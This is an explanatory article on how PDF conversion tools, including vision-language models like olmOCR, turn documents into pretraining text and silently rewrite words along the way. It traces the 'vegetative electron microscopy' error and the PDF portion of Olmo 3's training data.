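# Language models as document converters: how pretraining text counted as human gets rewritten

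## How documents become training text, and where models now do the work

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that often contains trillions of tokens. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. During training, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the correct token slightly more likely. In *olmOCR*, Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) write that these tokens come from billions of documents, and warn that badly extracted text can make training unstable or the finished model worse.

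Most corpora have drawn on web pages, whose code marks out headings and paragraphs. Hugging Face built *FinePDFs* (2025), an open corpus of text from PDFs, because the company had effectively used up the web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of that archive, but they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports, manuals and government papers. Before a PDF can enter a corpus, software has to turn it into plain text, a step called conversion that is harder than it sounds.

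### What the file contains

A PDF describes how a printed page looks. It holds commands that place letters, lines and pictures at given coordinates, and it doesn't have to record which letters form a paragraph. Poznanski and colleagues printed the contents of their own paper's PDF, which places a bold "o" at horizontal position 70.9 and height 709.5, then an "l" at 86.5 and the same height, and so on through the title. Nothing in the file marks these letters as a word or a title. In an example from *Extract Text from a PDF*, part of the manual for the open-source PDF library pypdf, the word "document" is stored as five fragments with spacing adjustments between them.

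A scanned PDF stores each page as a single image, so it has no text to extract until a program reads the image using optical character recognition (OCR). Some scanners run OCR as they scan and put the resulting text in a layer behind the image. pypdf can copy that layer, including any OCR errors.

Imagine one page of a local-history newsletter, made on a computer and saved as a PDF. The top line reads "Survey by Cathrine Wardlow", and the typist has left an "e" out of the surveyor's first name. Below it is a bar chart titled "Eels landed (tons)", with an axis marked 0, 20 and 40 and bars for 1900, 1910 and 1920. The first bar reaches 40 and the last stops halfway to 20. The page ends with a quotation from an old chronicle: "The eeles doe come up the river in such plentie that no man need goe hungrie."

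Models can now transcribe a page's text, describe its charts, and normalize its wording, which means correcting errors and modernizing old spelling. Whether a model's own words end up in the corpus depends on the job and the kind of tool.

### Tools that copy

Extractive conversion only selects or copies characters that the source already has. Its simplest form is the rule-based parser, which contains no trained model at all. The parser in pdfminer.six's *Converting a PDF file to text* works from distances. It puts two characters on the same line if the gap between them is small relative to their width and their heights overlap enough. Where the gap exceeds a second, smaller threshold, it inserts a space. It then groups neighboring lines into boxes and keeps merging the two closest boxes until it has an order for the page. From the newsletter, a parser of this kind might produce:

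> Survey by Cathrine Wardlow
>
> 0 20 40 1900 1910 1920 Eels landed (tons)
>
> The eeles doe come up the river in such plentie that no man need goe hungrie.

A human wrote every word of this text. The parser added only spaces and line breaks, so the typo and the old spelling remain. The chart's labels also remain, but its bars are gone, and the numbers mean nothing without them. Hugging Face found the same problem in real PDFs, with strings of tick labels and isolated numbers that had no text around them.

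Parsers need little compute, and Hugging Face puts their speed at more than ten pages a second on a single processor core. They can't extract text from a scan without a text layer, and they struggle with columns, tables and mathematics. A parser that guesses the layout wrongly can copy every character correctly and still put words side by side that were far apart in the original.

Some pipelines use a layout model to try to fix the guessing. One is Docling, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, described in *Docling* (Livathinos, Auer and colleagues, 2025). The program first collects the characters and their coordinates from the PDF and renders the page as an image. A trained detector then draws boxes on the image and labels each one as a paragraph, title, table, picture and so on. The program uses these boxes to group the characters into units, and a second model works out the rows and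 columns of tables. Both models determine only where text belongs, while the characters come from the file or, for a scan, from a separate OCR engine.

Livathinos and colleagues say that this design removes the risk of false content. That is true of invented sentences, because a detector that outputs boxes cannot write one, but the OCR engine can still misread a letter. Docling would leave "Cathrine" unchanged when converting the newsletter.

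Docling also has an option to have a small image-reading model describe every figure, as shown on its documentation page *Picture description inline*. One sample prompt is for "a detailed technical description" with a focus on diagrams and charts. With this option on, a pipeline that otherwise extracts existing text also outputs sentences written by the model rather than a person.

### Tools that write

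In generative conversion, a model writes the output token by token and can produce words the source does not contain. The usual tool is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. An end-to-end VLM receives a picture of the whole page and returns its text. Hugging Face credits this approach with the best reading order and the best handling of tables and mathematics, at about five pages a second on a high-end graphics processor. However, such a model can invent names, tables or entire pages in ways that are hard to detect.

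The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. A vision encoder turns the page image into a series of numerical codes called visual tokens. A connecting layer, the projector, converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then generates text from them.

The last step is where the trouble starts. Suppose the model has written "Survey by". It now computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far:

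p(next token | image, text so far)

The model picks a token, usually the most likely one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Each token's probability depends on both the image and the model's language prior, which is its expectation from training about which words are likely. The image makes "Cathrine" more likely, while the prior makes "Catherine" more likely because that spelling is far more common in the training text. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the output matches the image. If the letters are small or the encoder has compressed the page into few visual tokens, the image has less influence and the prior can outweigh it.

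Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, observed this in DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM that compresses pages heavily. They swapped letters inside words and rendered the result as a clean image. The model turned "ayreadl" into "already". Given "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", it wrote "expected", which matches neither the image nor the original. They also tested pages of random letters, where a language prior can't help. In the most compressed mode, the model's precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to about 20% on these pages. With more visual tokens per page, it was 62%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline that separates recognizing characters from any modeling of language, lost only about five points and stayed near 90%.

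Random letters are an extreme test, and some of that collapse may have another cause. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Ancient Greek and Arabic. They note that a model could make more errors on scrambled text because it corrects the text or because it handles unfamiliar strings badly. To investigate, they compared each token's probability with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced a Greek word with another real word, the choice depended less on the image than its ordinary letter confusions did, as would be expected if it were guessing from its prior. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. So a plausible wrong word doesn't prove that a model ignored the page, and models differ in how much they rely on the prior.

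On the newsletter, a VLM with instructions to transcribe the text and describe the figure might write the following, where bold type marks the words that no human wrote:

> Survey by **Catherine** Wardlow
>
> **The bar chart shows a steady decline in eels landed, from 40 tons in 1900 to 10 tons in 1920.**
>
> The eeles doe come up the river in such **plenty** that no man need goe hungrie.

The chart sentence is useful and more informative than the parser's row of numbers, but the model wrote all of it, including the 10 tons, which isn't printed on the page and which the model estimated from the height of a bar. "Catherine" and "plenty" are cases of silent rewriting, where the model replaces the source's wording with more plausible wording and doesn't mark the change. "Catherine" happens to be correct here, but the same change would be an error if the woman spelled her name "Cathrine", and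 the page alone isn't enough to tell which spelling is right.

Real systems do correct text this unevenly. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 systems and configurations on 175 page images from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. One VLM corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone. Others replaced people's names or added names to a list, often where the print was legible. The researchers had instructed every system that accepted free-form prompts to preserve spelling and not to invent text. There is no sharp line between changes like these and hallucination, which is fluent output that the source does not support.

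Without a version number, it can be unclear from a converter's name whether the tool copied a document's text or had a model write it. Hugging Face lists the 2024 version of MinerU among the pipelines that align a PDF's existing text with layout blocks. In 2026, Li and colleagues placed MinerU2.5-Pro among the hybrid tools, in which a layout stage cuts the page into regions and a VLM then writes the text of each one.

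### Models that clean

Normalization is often a separate step after transcription. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) uses a typical, simple workflow. A program splits raw OCR text into paragraphs and sends each one to Qwen3 8B, a mid-sized language model, with a prompt to return a corrected version. The model receives the text without the page image, so it has to rely on patterns learned in training and cannot check whether an odd word is a misreading or what the author wrote.

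If the VLM's text of the newsletter goes through such a step, the result might be:

> Survey by Catherine Wardlow
>
> Eel landings fell steadily, from 40 tons in 1900 to 10 tons in 1920. The eels come up the river in such plenty that no man needs to go hungry.

Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, measured how much this modernizing matters. They had language models correct OCR text from eighteenth-century English books and old Finnish newspapers. OpenAI's GPT-4o removed 58% of the character errors in the English text when the scoring treated the old long s (ſ) and the modern s as the same letter, and 35% when it did not. Older Finnish texts often have w for modern v, and GPT-4o's corrections to the Finnish text scored as a 12% improvement when the two letters were treated as the same and a 10% deterioration when they were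 not.

*Common Corpus* (2025) includes a small model, OCRerrcr, that flags tokens it classifies as OCR errors without changing the text.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a transcription is the word error rate (WER). It compares the output with a correct text of N words and counts the substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words, using the smallest number of changes that turns one text into the other:

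WER = (S + D + I) / N

The newsletter's running text, without the chart, has 20 words, four in the survey line and sixteen in the chronicle sentence. The parser got all of them right, so its word error rate (WER) is 0. The VLM substituted two words, "Catherine" and "plenty", so its WER is 2/20, or 10%. After the cleaning step, the text has six substitutions, one deletion ("doe") and one insertion ("to"), so the WER is 8/20, or 40%. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters.

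WER counts every wrong word equally. An old-fashioned OCR engine that read "river" as "rivcr" and "hungrie" as "hungric" would also score 10%, but anyone can see that "rivcr" is a mistake, while nobody would suspect "Catherine". Lee, Ak and colleagues found in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) that a VLM will often return "problem" for a printed "prbolem", whereas traditional engines have essentially no prior that would lead them to make such corrections. VLMs can alter text in this way even when they score better than traditional engines. On the Uruguayan pages, the best VLM had a median CER of 1.7%, against 5.7% for the best traditional engine, yet Gardella and colleagues still found the altered names in the output of VLMs.

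### Why it still counts as human text

Corpus builders usually label text by its source and seldom by how it was processed. For example, Poznanski and colleagues tabulate the pages used to train the olmOCR converter under two sources, PDFs from the web and public-domain books from the Internet Archive. GPT-4o generated the text paired with each page image, acting as the teacher model, a stronger model whose outputs train a smaller one. They disclose this in the paper, but the table's categories don't show it. Hugging Face likewise presents PDFs as a way to find more data without resorting to synthetic text, although a vision-language model transcribed the scanned ones.

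The habit is defensible, because a person did write the newsletter, and 18 of the 20 words in the VLM's running text are the original ones. But synthetic text is any text that a model wrote, whether or not it had a human source, and by that definition the chart description is entirely synthetic. The cleaned chronicle sentence comes close to rephrasing, in which developers have a model restate documents in new wording for training, but developers who rephrase know they are doing it. A source label also doesn't help anyone estimate the risk of model collapse, the loss of rare content and quality when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones.

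File formats make the omission easy. Docling's internal format has fields for page numbers and document origin, and its JSON export keeps them. Livathinos and colleagues note that Markdown, a simple text format common in corpus work, cannot hold all of that information. Plain text holds none of it. A provenance record is data that travels with a text and shows where it came from and what was done to it. Unless someone keeps one separately, the newsletter enters the corpus as a string of words, perhaps with the address of a PDF, and "Catherine" looks just like something the typist wrote.

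## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a parsing error that reached language models

Researchers can seldom trace a conversion error from a printed page to a finished model. They have come closest with "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that originated in scanned journal articles from the 1950s. By 2025, several well-known language models would produce it. The error arose when conventional digitization software, which used no language model, copied real words from the page in the wrong order.

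Each half of the phrase is an ordinary scientific term. Biologists call a bacterium vegetative when it is growing and dividing rather than dormant as a spore. Electron microscopy makes images with a beam of electrons. In scanning electron microscopy (SEM), a very common form, the beam sweeps across the surface of the sample.

### Two columns read as one

Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent research, suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. The news site Retraction Watch, which covers withdrawn scientific papers, reported his idea in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025). According to a reader of the story, the left-hand sentence is about what happens to "the vegetative cell wall", and the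 right-hand one is about an effect examined "by means of electron microscopy".

Before an OCR engine reads a page like this, it has to find the gutter, the white strip between the columns. If it misses the gutter, it reads straight across both columns, so every line gets a false join in the middle. Most such joins are obvious nonsense. This one happened to make a grammatical phrase that looks like the name of a laboratory technique, and a spelling checker would pass it because all three words are spelled correctly.

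Retraction Watch noted that a Google search for the phrase returns the 1959 article. That is weak evidence by itself, because search engines also return pages where the words appear separately. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, April 2025) provides better evidence. It traces the phrase to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* and includes excerpts that show how misread column breaks produce it.

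### How the phrase got into new papers

The phrase appeared decades later, mostly in papers with authors from Iran. Snoswell and colleagues cite two, from 2017 and 2019, that used it in English captions and abstracts. Nobody seems to have objected until November 2022, when a Russian chemist saw it in a paper on wastewater and commented on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published research. The chemist also told Magazinov, who found more examples through Google Scholar.

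Magazinov speculated that an AI model had picked up the merged phrase from the 1959 article and repeated it in machine-generated text, which a network of fraudulent authors then plagiarized.

Readers of the story soon proposed a different origin. In written Persian, the words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot. If an author mistypes the word or a program misreads it, "scanning electron microscope" becomes "vegetative electron microscope" in English translation. Retraction Watch later presented a Persian typo, rather than AI use, as a possible origin of the phrase.

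The typo is the better explanation for the earliest papers. They came out in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model and the first known to produce the phrase. The typo also accounts for where the phrase appears. A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Hat noticed that many of the papers print "SEM" right beside it, as in "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". The S stands for "scanning", so the phrase evidently refers to an ordinary scanning electron microscope. Another reader found a 2020 paper from an Iranian journal that has the phrase in its web abstract but not in the PDF, which would make sense if someone had translated the abstract separately for the website.

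Magazinov's explanation does not fit this pattern well. A model that had memorized a line about bacterial cell walls would not be especially likely to reproduce part of it in a description of laboratory equipment, where "scanning electron microscopy" is far more common. Other software could still be involved. One reader of the Retraction Watch story suggested AI-powered translation, which could have introduced the wrong word without having been trained on the 1959 article.

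The two errors may also have reinforced each other. Commenters on Language Hat suggested that a translator who doubted the phrase could have searched for it, found the badly digitized 1959 article and concluded that the term was real. This is plausible, but nobody has identified a translator who did so.

Snoswell and colleagues accept that both errors occurred and call the overlap a remarkable coincidence. They also think language models helped the phrase spread, because it became more frequent in the 2020s, when models that could produce it were available. The timing is also consistent with authors copying from one another, and no one has shown that the phrase in any particular paper came from a model.

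### What the journals did

Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy" on Google Scholar in April 2025. One retraction and two corrections had been reported by then.

Springer Nature published the wastewater paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* in 2022 and retracted it in 2024 after an investigation of a number of articles. According to Retraction Watch, the stated concerns included compromised peer review, irrelevant references, nonstandard phrases and papers outside the journal's scope. Another investigator had already matched the paper to a Persian-language Telegram advertisement offering authorship.

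The publisher MDPI corrected a different paper, changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" and removing irrelevant citations. The correction is further evidence for the typo, since "scanning" is the word that the Persian confusion would have replaced.

Elsevier at first defended the wording. The phrase appeared in a February 2024 article about agricultural waste, in a sentence on cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. The journal's editor-in-chief took it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov replied that bacterial cellulose is not a vegetative structure. A commenter on Language Hat then found that the sentence summarized a 2011 study by other researchers, which had used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier later issued a correction.

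Fraud investigators now use the phrase as a marker. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches 130 million articles a week for known signs of misconduct, includes it among its search terms. A hit is a reason to look at a paper more closely, but it doesn't show whether a typo, a translation program or a language model introduced the phrase.

### Testing the models

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data in detail, so the team examined the models' output. They gave each model snippets of the original 1950s papers and checked whether it continued with the nonsense phrase or something more sensible.

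| Model | Released | Completed with the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 2018 | No |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | No |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 2024 | Yes |

They also looked at the probabilities of completions from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5. The 17 most likely completions all gave the phrase, but were only 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

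The team named Common Crawl, the public web archive, as the most likely route after comparing the known training data of models that did and didn't produce the phrase. GPT-3 produced it, and its training data included a large amount of Common Crawl. GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to, and Google had trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that the team could make this comparison only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists the archive as a source.

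This inference is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-3's training data also included two collections of books that OpenAI has never described in detail, and either could have contained a scanned journal volume. GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorize more of the rare text they are trained on, so GPT-2 may have been trained on the phrase without retaining it. Finding the merged text in Common Crawl would be stronger evidence, but the archive holds millions of gigabytes, and Snoswell and colleagues note that most researchers outside large technology companies lack the computing power to work with it.

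More generally, a correct completion doesn't strictly prove that a particular document was in a model's training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes experiments on Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, two families of open models, using passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for Gemma-2 to have seen in its original training. Further training on texts chosen to evade the usual overlap test, which looks for shared runs of tokens, could still make a model complete a passage word for word. This requires deliberately prepared data, so it is unlikely to explain what GPT-3 did.

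The Queensland team's tests support only half of Magazinov's theory, although Freethink writes that they "seemingly" proved him right. Because the prompts came from the 1950s papers, the completions are good evidence that some form of the merged text reached GPT-3. They are little evidence that a model would produce the phrase without such a prompt while helping someone write about wastewater or cellulose, which would have had to happen for models to spread it through the literature. The most likely explanation is that the column error put the phrase into the models, while the Persian typo put it into the first of the new papers. It is still unknown whether the models then contributed to its appearance in later papers.

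### Why anyone could find it

All of this detective work depended on the phrase being absurd. Suppose a string of words appears in a corpus *e* times by mistake and *l* times because a writer meant it. The share of search results that are mistakes is then:

e / (e + l)

For "vegetative electron microscopy", *l* was practically zero until people began writing about the phrase itself. Almost every result was therefore a mistake of some kind, so a single Google Scholar search could turn up more suspect papers.

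In the newsletter from the previous section, a model changed "Cathrine" to "Catherine". If a corpus contains a million genuine Catherines and a hundred that a converter created, about one in ten thousand search results for "Catherine" is a mistake, and its text looks the same as the others. Searching for "Cathrine" won't find these mistakes, because the conversion removed that spelling.

The completion test has the same limitation. GPT-3's answer was informative because a model that had never seen the merged text would have been very unlikely to write those words. But a model could write "Catherine" after "Survey by" for many reasons besides having seen such an error in training.

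Automatic filters can even favor errors that read fluently. Some corpus builders discard passages if a small language model assigns them a low probability. A page with merged columns should score badly because the sense breaks in the middle of every line, but an error that replaces an unusual word with a common one tends to improve the score.

Even a nonsense phrase is hard to trace until someone notices it. "Vegetative electron microscopy" got past reviewers and editors at several journals, and five years passed between the 2017 paper and the first known complaint. Witzenberger's team could test models for the phrase because they already knew to look for it, and Freethink points out that their method cannot find errors nobody has noticed. Snoswell and colleagues say keyword filters have the same limit and would also delete legitimate discussions of the phrase, including their own article.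 They think it highly likely that models contain other errors of this kind.

End-to-end VLMs should make this mistake less often, but a search of the corpus won't find text they have silently rewritten. Finding it requires comparing the converted text with the original page.

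## The olmOCR pipeline and the Olmo 3 corpus

olmOCR has the fullest public record of any converter that writes text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, released its model, training data, benchmark and code. Ai2 also used olmOCR to convert more than 100 million PDFs into about a trillion tokens of text. This became the second-largest source of pretraining text for Olmo 3, Ai2's 2025 family of language models.

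### From page to text

olmOCR converts one page at a time, and its first version worked from two inputs. One was a picture of the page, 1,024 pixels along its longer edge. On US letter paper that is about 93 pixels to the inch, so a lowercase letter in 10-point type is only about six pixels high. The other was anchor text, which consists of pieces of text that pypdf copies out of the file along with their coordinates. If a page had too much text for the prompt, the program gave priority to the pieces at the start and end.

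Both inputs went to a VLM with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ai2 had taken an existing model and trained it further for this one job, which is called fine-tuning. The model returned the page's text in reading order, without headers and footers, and wrote equations and tables in markup.

In their first paper on olmOCR, the developers wrote that models given only the picture tended to complete unfinished sentences, and sometimes made up longer passages where the picture was ambiguous. Anchor text reduced both problems, though they reported this as an observation rather than a measured rate. A plausible explanation is that anchor text shows the model where to stop. Suppose the newsletter's chronicle quotation ran on to a second page, so that the first page ended with "that no man need". A faithful transcription stops there, but sentences rarely end on "need", so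 the language prior favors another word. The only sign in the picture that the model should stop is the blank paper below the last line. The anchor text also breaks off at "need", and language models are very good at copying a string from their prompt, so stopping becomes much more likely. Giving priority to pieces at the start and end of a page also helps, because sentences break there.

A scan without a text layer has no anchor text, so the model must rely on the page image alone. Version 2 may not use anchor text, since its announcement, Ai2's *olmOCR 2* (2025), mentions only a page image as input.

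### Retries and the fallback

Sometimes the model repeats a phrase endlessly and never produces the token that ends the text. The program then has to try again, and the setting that matters is the temperature, T. It changes each token's probability *p* to

p^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

A low temperature makes the model pick its first choice nearly every time, which improves accuracy but makes endless loops more likely. The first release used a default temperature of 0.8. If the model gives "Cathrine", the spelling on the page, a probability of 60% and "Catherine" 40%, it will write "Catherine" about 38% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and less than 2% of the time at 0.1.

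*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes a later scheme that starts at a temperature of 0.1 and raises it by 0.1, up to 0.8, each time the model fails to end a page. The paper reports a gain of 4.6 points on Ai2's benchmark from this change. An overview, *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026), reports a gain of only about 0.3 points over a fixed temperature. Both figures could be right if the second comparison used a low fixed temperature instead of 0.8.

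The first version of olmOCR had to write its output in JSON, a data format that requires paired quotation marks, and roughly 40% of pages needed a retry. Switching to YAML, a simpler format, cut that to around 1%.

If the model keeps failing, the program falls back on pdftotext, a rule-based parser. A converted document can therefore contain both pages the model wrote and pages the parser copied.

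### Learning from GPT-4o

For version 1, Ai2 fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, on GPT-4o's transcriptions of about 266,000 pages. Training treated these transcriptions as correct, so if GPT-4o changed a visible "Cathrine" to "Catherine", the smaller model was rewarded for doing the same.

The developers measured how closely olmOCR imitated GPT-4o by aligning the words of their transcriptions and calculating the share that matched. olmOCR scored 0.875, higher than the 0.833 scored by GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's own smaller model. Even two runs of GPT-4o scored only 0.954 against each other.

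None of these numbers measures fidelity to the page. In the newsletter example, the VLM changed two of the 20 words of running text. If that VLM were the teacher, a student that repeated both changes would score 1.00, while one that copied the page perfectly would score 0.90 because it would match the teacher on only 18 words.

For version 2, Ai2 used GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, to transcribe 267,962 pages from over 100,000 PDFs. The team discarded a page if, for example, its formulas or tables failed to display properly. Such a filter catches broken markup but misses a name that the model has corrected. Poznanski and colleagues trained one model on each set of transcriptions, and the overall benchmark scores were about the same, at 78.5 with the old set and 78.3 with the new one.

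### Reinforcement learning on rebuilt pages

Version 2 then went through a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and a score determines which ones to make more likely. This needs pages with a known correct answer. Ai2 got them from a third model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in several steps:

1. Claude looks at a real page and describes its layout.
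2. It writes HTML, the code of web pages, that reproduces the page.
3. It compares a picture of its HTML with the original and revises the code.
4. A program reads the finished HTML and generates pass/fail tests from it, such as whether a certain table cell is to the right of another.

The result was 2,186 pages with 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page, at a cost of roughly 12 cents a page.

Claude makes reading errors too, but Poznanski and colleagues argue that these do no harm here, and they are right about the scoring. If Claude misreads "Cathrine" and writes "Catherine" in its HTML, olmOCR sees "Catherine" as well, because at this stage it reads a picture of the HTML rather than the original page. The picture therefore agrees with the tests. The pages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lack this protection because they pair the original picture with the teacher's text.

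There may still be an indirect effect. If Claude corrects spelling as it rebuilds pages, those pages will contain fewer typos than real ones, and olmOCR will train on fewer examples of typos being copied.

For each page, olmOCR writes 28 versions. The main reward *r* for a version is the share of tests that it passes, so four out of six gives 0.67. There are also small rewards for ending properly and for putting a few facts about the page at the top. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each version with the others of the same page. In its standard form, version *i* gets the score

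(r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes versions with positive scores more likely and ones with negative scores less likely. If no test covers the surveyor's name, "Cathrine" and "Catherine" get the same reward, so this stage doesn't train the model to favor either spelling. Ai2 ran this training six times with different random starting points and averaged the resulting models.

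### What the benchmark misses

The benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, has about 7,000 pass/fail tests on 1,400 documents, including academic papers, old letters, dictionaries and mathematics textbooks. Language models drafted many of the tests, and people checked every one by hand.

Poznanski and colleagues prefer such tests to edit distance, the family of measures that includes WER, because edit distance penalizes harmless differences. A figure caption can reasonably come before or after a paragraph, but a word-by-word comparison counts many errors if the output and the reference order them differently. The same formula can also be written several ways in LaTeX, the standard markup for mathematics. In one of their examples, the output closer to the reference by edit distance displays the wrong symbol, while the more distant output displays correctly.

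The scores rose quickly over the course of 2025:

| Version of olmOCR | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| First release, February 2025 | 68.2 |
| + retries at rising temperature | 72.8 |
| + same order of text and image in training and use | 75.8 |
| + newer base model, larger images, other changes | 78.5 |
| + training on blank pages | 78.5 |
| + reinforcement learning, averaged models | 82.4 |

The 2026 overview gives the final score as 82.3. It lists GPT-4o at 69.7 and GPT-4.1 at 71.0, so the first release came close to its teacher and version 2 is well ahead of both. Version 2 is still weakest on old scans, where it passes only 47.5% of the tests and reinforcement learning added little.

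The 82.3 score is much less clear as a measure of silent rewriting. Each document has about five tests, and a test for the presence of text looks for one chosen phrase. Suppose the newsletter had one test for the phrase "come up the river" and another for whether the survey line comes before the quotation. The VLM's version would pass both, even though it contains the rewritten words "Catherine" and "plenty". It would fail a test for "Cathrine Wardlow", and some of the real tests do look for names, but they would catch this change only if someone had chosen that name to test.

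Additions are even harder to catch, because an invented sentence in good English would usually pass every test. The tests for unwanted text check mainly for headers, footers and page numbers, and another set checks for endless repetition and characters from the wrong alphabet.

Poznanski and colleagues found that a bug had removed all blank pages from the training data. The model had never learned to return nothing, so it hallucinated text when given a blank page. The overall benchmark score in the table stayed at 78.5 after they fixed the bug and retrained the model, so it did not reflect this failure.

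### The same papers through two converters

In their first paper, the olmOCR developers also tested whether better conversion produces a better language model. They used academic papers from peS2o, an earlier Ai2 corpus. Its text had been extracted with Grobid, an open-source tool for scientific PDFs, and then cleaned with some rules. The developers found the original PDFs and converted them again with olmOCR. They then continued training a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on 50 billion tokens of either the Grobid text or the olmOCR text.

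| Benchmark | Task | Grobid | olmOCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 61.1 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 75.0 | 76.4 | +1.4 |
| DROP | Questions that need reading and arithmetic | 42.3 | 43.7 | +1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation | 57.4 | 62.6 | +5.2 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions from web searches | 29.4 | 29.1 | −0.3 |
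| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 58.3 | 58.0 | −0.3 |
| Average | | 53.9 | 55.2 | +1.2 before rounding |

The differences add up to 7.4 points, and HellaSwag accounts for 5.2 of them, or 70%. Without it, the average rises only from 53.2 to 53.7.

HellaSwag gives a model the start of a short description of an everyday activity and asks which of four endings fits best. Oddly, changing how scientific papers were converted affected this score most and barely changed scores on factual questions. One explanation is that Grobid's text has more broken sentences, stray captions and mangled formulas, so a model trained on it gets less practice with connected prose. A converter that smooths an author's wording would also supply more fluent prose, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. With one training run per version, differences of a few tenths of a point could easily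 be due to chance.

The result is decent evidence that olmOCR's text is at least as useful for training as Grobid's, but not that the text is more accurate, because a model can learn to choose sensible endings from a corpus that contains wrong names.

### What a page costs

Converting a whole crawl with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 would have been expensive, which is the main reason to train a small imitator. The 2026 overview gives olmOCR's cost as $165 per 10,000 pages. This is wrong by a factor of 100, as the paper's own appendix makes clear. There, Poznanski and colleagues report that olmOCR converted 10,000 pages in 36 minutes and 47 seconds on one H100, a high-end graphics processor that rents for $2.69 an hour:

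(36.78 / 60) hours × $2.69 per hour ≈ $1.65

The $165 is therefore the price of a million pages. Other entries in the same cost column fit this reading. Mistral, a French AI company, charges $1 per 1,000 pages for its OCR service, and the column lists it at $1,000, the price of a million pages. Ai2 put the cost at less than $2 per 10,000 pages in its announcement of version 2, and at less than $200 per million on the olmOCR toolkit page. The first paper reported $190 per million.

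The comparison uses the same wrong unit for every system, so the cost ratios are still correct. GPT-4.1 is listed at $6,112, which makes olmOCR about 37 times cheaper.

The unit makes a large difference to the cost of converting a whole corpus. olmOCR writes about 3,500 tokens a second, which at the speed above is about 770 tokens a page, so a trillion tokens would be about 1.3 billion pages. Converting them with olmOCR would cost a little over $200,000 at the correct price and more than $21 million at the misprinted one. GPT-4.1 would cost around $8 million at its correct price. The real bill for Olmo 3 will have been somewhat higher than $200,000, because Ai2 converted many documents that it later threw away.

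### How much of it Olmo 3 read

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, set out what happened to the PDFs. Ai2's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, and the team then filtered the collection in stages:

| Stage | PDFs remaining |
|---|---|
| Crawl, up to December 2024 | 238 million |
| Language and spam filters, conversion, limit on fallback pages | 160 million |
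| Removal of near-duplicates | 156 million |
| Removal of documents with sensitive personal information | 148 million |
| Removal of remaining non-English text and of documents heavy in tables or numbers | 108 million |

The finished pool contains 972 billion tokens and, by the report's count, 101 million documents. The main pretraining mix includes 805 billion of those tokens, or 13.6% of its 5.93 trillion. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens, of which probably around 750 billion came from PDFs.

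PDF text also appears in both later stages of training. The second stage uses 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data, 5 billion of them from PDFs. The third stage trains the models to handle long inputs. For the smaller model, it uses 50 billion tokens, of which about 9 billion are plain PDF text and another 8 billion are PDF text with exercises written by an older Olmo model.

Ettinger and colleagues dropped any document that needed the pdftotext fallback on more than 1 in 250 pages, so a document shorter than 250 pages was dropped if even one page needed it. The rule makes sense as quality control, since pages the VLM fails to convert are often messy. But it also means that the VLM wrote every page of the shorter documents that survived and at least 99.6% of the pages of the longer ones, so almost none of the PDF text in Olmo 3 was copied directly from a file.

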